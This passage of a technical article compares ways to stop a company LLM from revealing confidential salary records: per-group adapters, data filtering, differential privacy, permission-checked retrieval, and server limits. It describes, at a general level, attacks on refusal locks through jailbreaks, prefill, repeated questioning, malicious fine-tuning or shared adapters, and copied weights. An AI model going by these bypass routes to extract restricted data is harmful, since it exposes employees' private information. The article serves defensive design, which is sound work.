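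The firm could keep the complete model for the personnel department and give everyone else the copy with the reserved part removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* is about removing dangerous knowledge permanently, so this use would need its own tests. Since the firm adds its records after pretraining, it can get the same separation more simply.

### Why an adapter that isn't loaded can't leak

The firm can freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights, an adapter, on the staff records. In LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, each weight matrix *W* of the frozen model gets an addition *B_iA_i*, the product of two thin matrices that the developer trains on document group *i*. When a user logs in, the server loads only the additions for the groups that person may read:

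$$W_{\text{user}} = W + \sum_{i \in \text{allowed}} B_i A_i$$

The salaries affected only the personnel adapter. When a salesman logs in, that adapter isn't in the sum, so his *W*_user would be exactly the same whatever Brandt earned. No jailbreak, prefill or repeated questioning can extract her salary from weights that don't depend on it. A refusal lock leaves the salary in the weights, so it has to hold against every prompt.

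The argument holds only if the frozen model and the other adapters have not learned from the records, and the server knows who is asking. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) proves that its adapter system enforces permissions correctly, assuming users can't tamper with their credentials. It also reports that a version that stated the access rules in the prompt was ineffective.

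The choice among permitted adapters must not depend on the records either. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) rules out the adapters a user may not use, then uses a small statistical model to pick the one most relevant to the question. *AC-LoRA*, a system for company chatbots, likewise chooses adapters by permission and by similarity to the question. The model in *AdapterSwap* was fitted on samples from every group, including restricted ones, so restricted text could slightly influence which permitted adapter it picks. The firm can avoid this small leak by choosing adapters based on the login alone.

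*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* objects that restricted knowledge can't be cleanly separated from general ability. This objection applies to a model that has already learned both together. Training a separate adapter on new facts, such as salaries, avoids the problem, though it can't remove anything the frozen model learned in pretraining.

### What it costs to combine clearances

Fleshman and colleagues treated each of 21 websites as a separate access group and trained an adapter on each. They gave each model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, so a model that has memorized the page scores close to 1.

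| Base model | Right group's adapter excluded | Best-matching adapter | Best two mixed | Best three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 16.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 68.0 | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.2 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 |

Excluding the right adapter made the models much worse at completing the pages, as expected. The figures don't precisely measure what remained, because the system loaded the next-best adapter instead of none, and the base models may have seen some of these public pages in pretraining.

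The last two columns show a problem for users with more than one clearance. The right adapter was among the best two at least 82% of the time, but on three of the four models, mixing two adapters gave worse results than excluding the right one. A manager cleared for both the personnel and the legal files might therefore get worse results from the model than someone cleared for neither.

*Permissioned LLMs* compares three ways to serve such a manager. Activate runs both adapters at once, Merge combines their weights into one adapter, and Union trains a new adapter on both groups' documents. The utility gap is how much more accurately a model answers a group's questions with that group's adapters than with other groups' adapters. For Llama-3.1-8B with two groups of general-knowledge questions, the gap was 0.20 with Activate, 0.18 with Merge and 0.59 with Union. The smaller gaps mostly reflect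 worse answers for authorised users rather than better answers for outsiders.

Union works well, but the number of adapters can grow exponentially with the number of groups. With *n* groups there are 2^*n* − 1 possible combinations, or 1,023 for ten departments, and each department's documents appear in 512 of them. AdapterSwap lets a firm delete a record by retraining a single adapter, which has less than 0.1% of the base model's parameters. But if every combination were in use, deleting Brandt's record would mean retraining 512 adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues expect a real company to need far fewer combinations.

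A better merging method would avoid this problem, but nobody seems to have one yet. One theory is that adapters interfere because their changes to the weights point in overlapping directions. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested a merging method that averages the directions and the sizes of the changes separately. For pairs of groups on Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.00532, the same as plain averaging. Both methods got only about half a percent of the questions right, so the experiment could hardly have shown a difference, and the result is only weak evidence against the theory.

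The main score in these papers, the Domain Distinguishability Index, measures how well an auditor can tell one group's training documents from another's by how the model responds to them. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1. Jayaraman and colleagues treat a value near 1 as proof that access control is working, because the loaded adapter clearly belongs to the right group. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues treat a high value as a privacy problem, and conclude from scores of about 0.65 that their own system doesn't provide strict isolation. Both readings make sense, because the index measures how strongly a loaded adapter reflects its training data. Testers should be careful with it, though, because it doesn't measure whether an unloaded adapter leaks. To check that, the firm should load everything except the personnel adapter, ask for the salaries, and compare the answers with those of a control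 model that never had the records.

Adapters also separate information only where the firm has divided it. Anyone who may load the personnel adapter can ask it about all 200 people, so the officer at the subsidiary who may see only 20 records needs her own adapter. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERMIT* that this kind of static partitioning scales poorly as roles and permission levels multiply.

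### Leaving the records out of training

If the records never enter training, fine-tuning can't bring them back. With *Y* for Brandt's salary, θ for weights trained without it, and *U* for any fine-tuning that doesn't itself use the salary,

$$I(\theta; Y) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

If a model's weights don't depend on a number, an attacker can't extract information about that number by processing them. The attacker can still guess, and can guess better after learning the firm's pay scale, but gets no information about the number from the model beyond what was already in the fine-tuning examples.

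The large experiment on leaving data out dealt with a harder problem, since dangerous biology is scattered across the web and builds on ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight through.
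2. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to exclude. A stricter version of the filter skipped this stage and dropped every document that the list had caught.

Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 305 million tokens of scientific text on the excluded subject. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the defences added after training. Fine-tuning on WikiText, which had quickly undone circuit-breaking, did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the excluded subject.

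Even this understates how well a salary is protected. The attacker in the experiment had 305 million tokens of relevant biology text to train the model on. Someone who wants Brandt's salary has no such text, because any text that could teach the model her salary would already contain it.

The hard part of filtering is finding every mention of a salary. The firm can easily leave out a file of 200 records, but if it trains on emails, budgets and minutes, it has to search those too. Shilov and colleagues note that one classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents only at a setting where 56% of what it flagged was harmless. If 500 of the firm's emails mentioned somebody's pay, a filter that caught 98% would miss ten. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment with a bilingual model, filtering lost much of its effect when it missed even a small share of the restricted text, and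 selective masking was more robust to such misses.

Adding false records to filtering is unlikely to help. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately wrong biology and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The training often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because they became familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the test.

Training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's data can change the model much, is a compromise between excluding the records and including them. It ensures that including someone's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. Wutschitz and colleagues note that values of ε up to 10 have blocked attacks in practice, although at ε = 10 the guarantee allows a factor of about 22,000. The guarantee also weakens when the same fact appears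 in several people's documents. Differential privacy doesn't distinguish between users, so if the noise keeps the model from learning Brandt's salary, the personnel department can't get it from the model either.

### Supplying the records at query time

A personnel officer still needs answers about pay, and the filtered biology models show how a model without that knowledge can give them. These models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. This ability is a weakness for dangerous biology, since a user with a search tool can supply the missing facts, but our firm needs it for retrieval with a permission check. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a provider would open a database of hazardous knowledge only to trusted users.

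Wutschitz and colleagues used two collections of scientific articles to compare retrieval with an untuned public model, a model fine-tuned on all the articles with differential privacy, and a separate model for each user. Retrieval and separate models both met the non-interference standard, but separate models didn't scale to many users. Retrieval gave the most useful results. It also makes access easiest to change. When an officer leaves the personnel department, the firm removes her from the access list, and the system stops retrieving salary records for her.

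The permission check has to be as fine-grained as the permissions. If a team leader may see Brandt's job title but not her pay, and both are in one document, retrieving the whole document puts her salary in the prompt. To handle this, Sun and colleagues built *PERMIT*, which steers the model's activations according to the user's permissions while the model writes. On medical documents with four roles and four permission levels for each, it disclosed restricted information in 0.0% to 2.5% of test cases. One leak in 40 is too many for payroll, and ordinary software can delete the salary field before the model sees the record. Steering is more useful for free text, such as a disciplinary report, where software can't remove the restricted parts as cleanly.

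### Keeping the lock and limiting access

A firm that has already trained salary records into its model may prefer to restrict how people can use it. It can forbid prefill, limit how many times a user can ask similar questions, inspect fine-tuning uploads and filter the model's output. Each measure costs little and blocks a particular attack, but the salaries remain in the weights.

Forbidding prefill is the simplest of these defenses, and it blocks one of the most effective ways to get past a refusal. An output filter will miss some disclosures, as Google's did when Gemini recited *Sapiens*.

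Both the sales letters and the subsidiary's 20 records would pass an inspection of uploads, so the provider would do better to test the fine-tuned copy. Before handing it over, the provider can ask it for 100 salaries that weren't in the upload and withhold it if it reveals any. The test should include several phrasings and a few jailbreaks, since a copy that refuses plain requests may still have a weakened restriction.

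Li and colleagues note in their survey that an attacker can publish an adapter on a sharing site and wait for someone to download it. Upload checks miss this route. If the sales office loads an adapter advertised as writing better letters, the office changes the model's behaviour without uploading anything, so the firm also has to control what its own staff add to the model.

The firm enforces all of these limits on its server, so they don't apply to a copy of the weights. Removing the restriction from a copy may take less than an hour.

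### Matching the options to the attacker

The firm should choose based on the deepest access an untrusted person might gain. For staff records, that suggests retrieval with a permission check, which costs little and lets the firm correct or delete a salary at once. A personnel adapter is better only if the department needs a model trained on its documents. The table assumes that the server identifies users correctly and that the shared model hasn't learned any salaries from other sources.

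| Where the salaries are, and what protects them | Chat only | Chat with prefill or many samples | Fine-tuning service | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the shared weights, behind a password or refusal lock | May stop casual questions; automated jailbreaks often succeed | Weaker still | Fails; a few of the locked records may be enough | Fails |
| In the shared weights, with training against tampering | Needs its own jailbreak tests | Needs its own tests | May survive brief tuning | Fails, typically within several hundred steps |
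| In the shared weights, with access limits | Output filter catches plain leaks | Holds only as far as the server blocks prefill and repeated questions | Depends on testing every tuned copy | Limits no longer apply |
| In a personnel adapter or a removable part of the model | Holds if the server doesn't load it | Holds if the server doesn't load it | Holds if the provider tunes a copy without it | Holds unless the attacker copies that part too |
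| In a document store, with a permission check | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds unless the attacker copies the store too |
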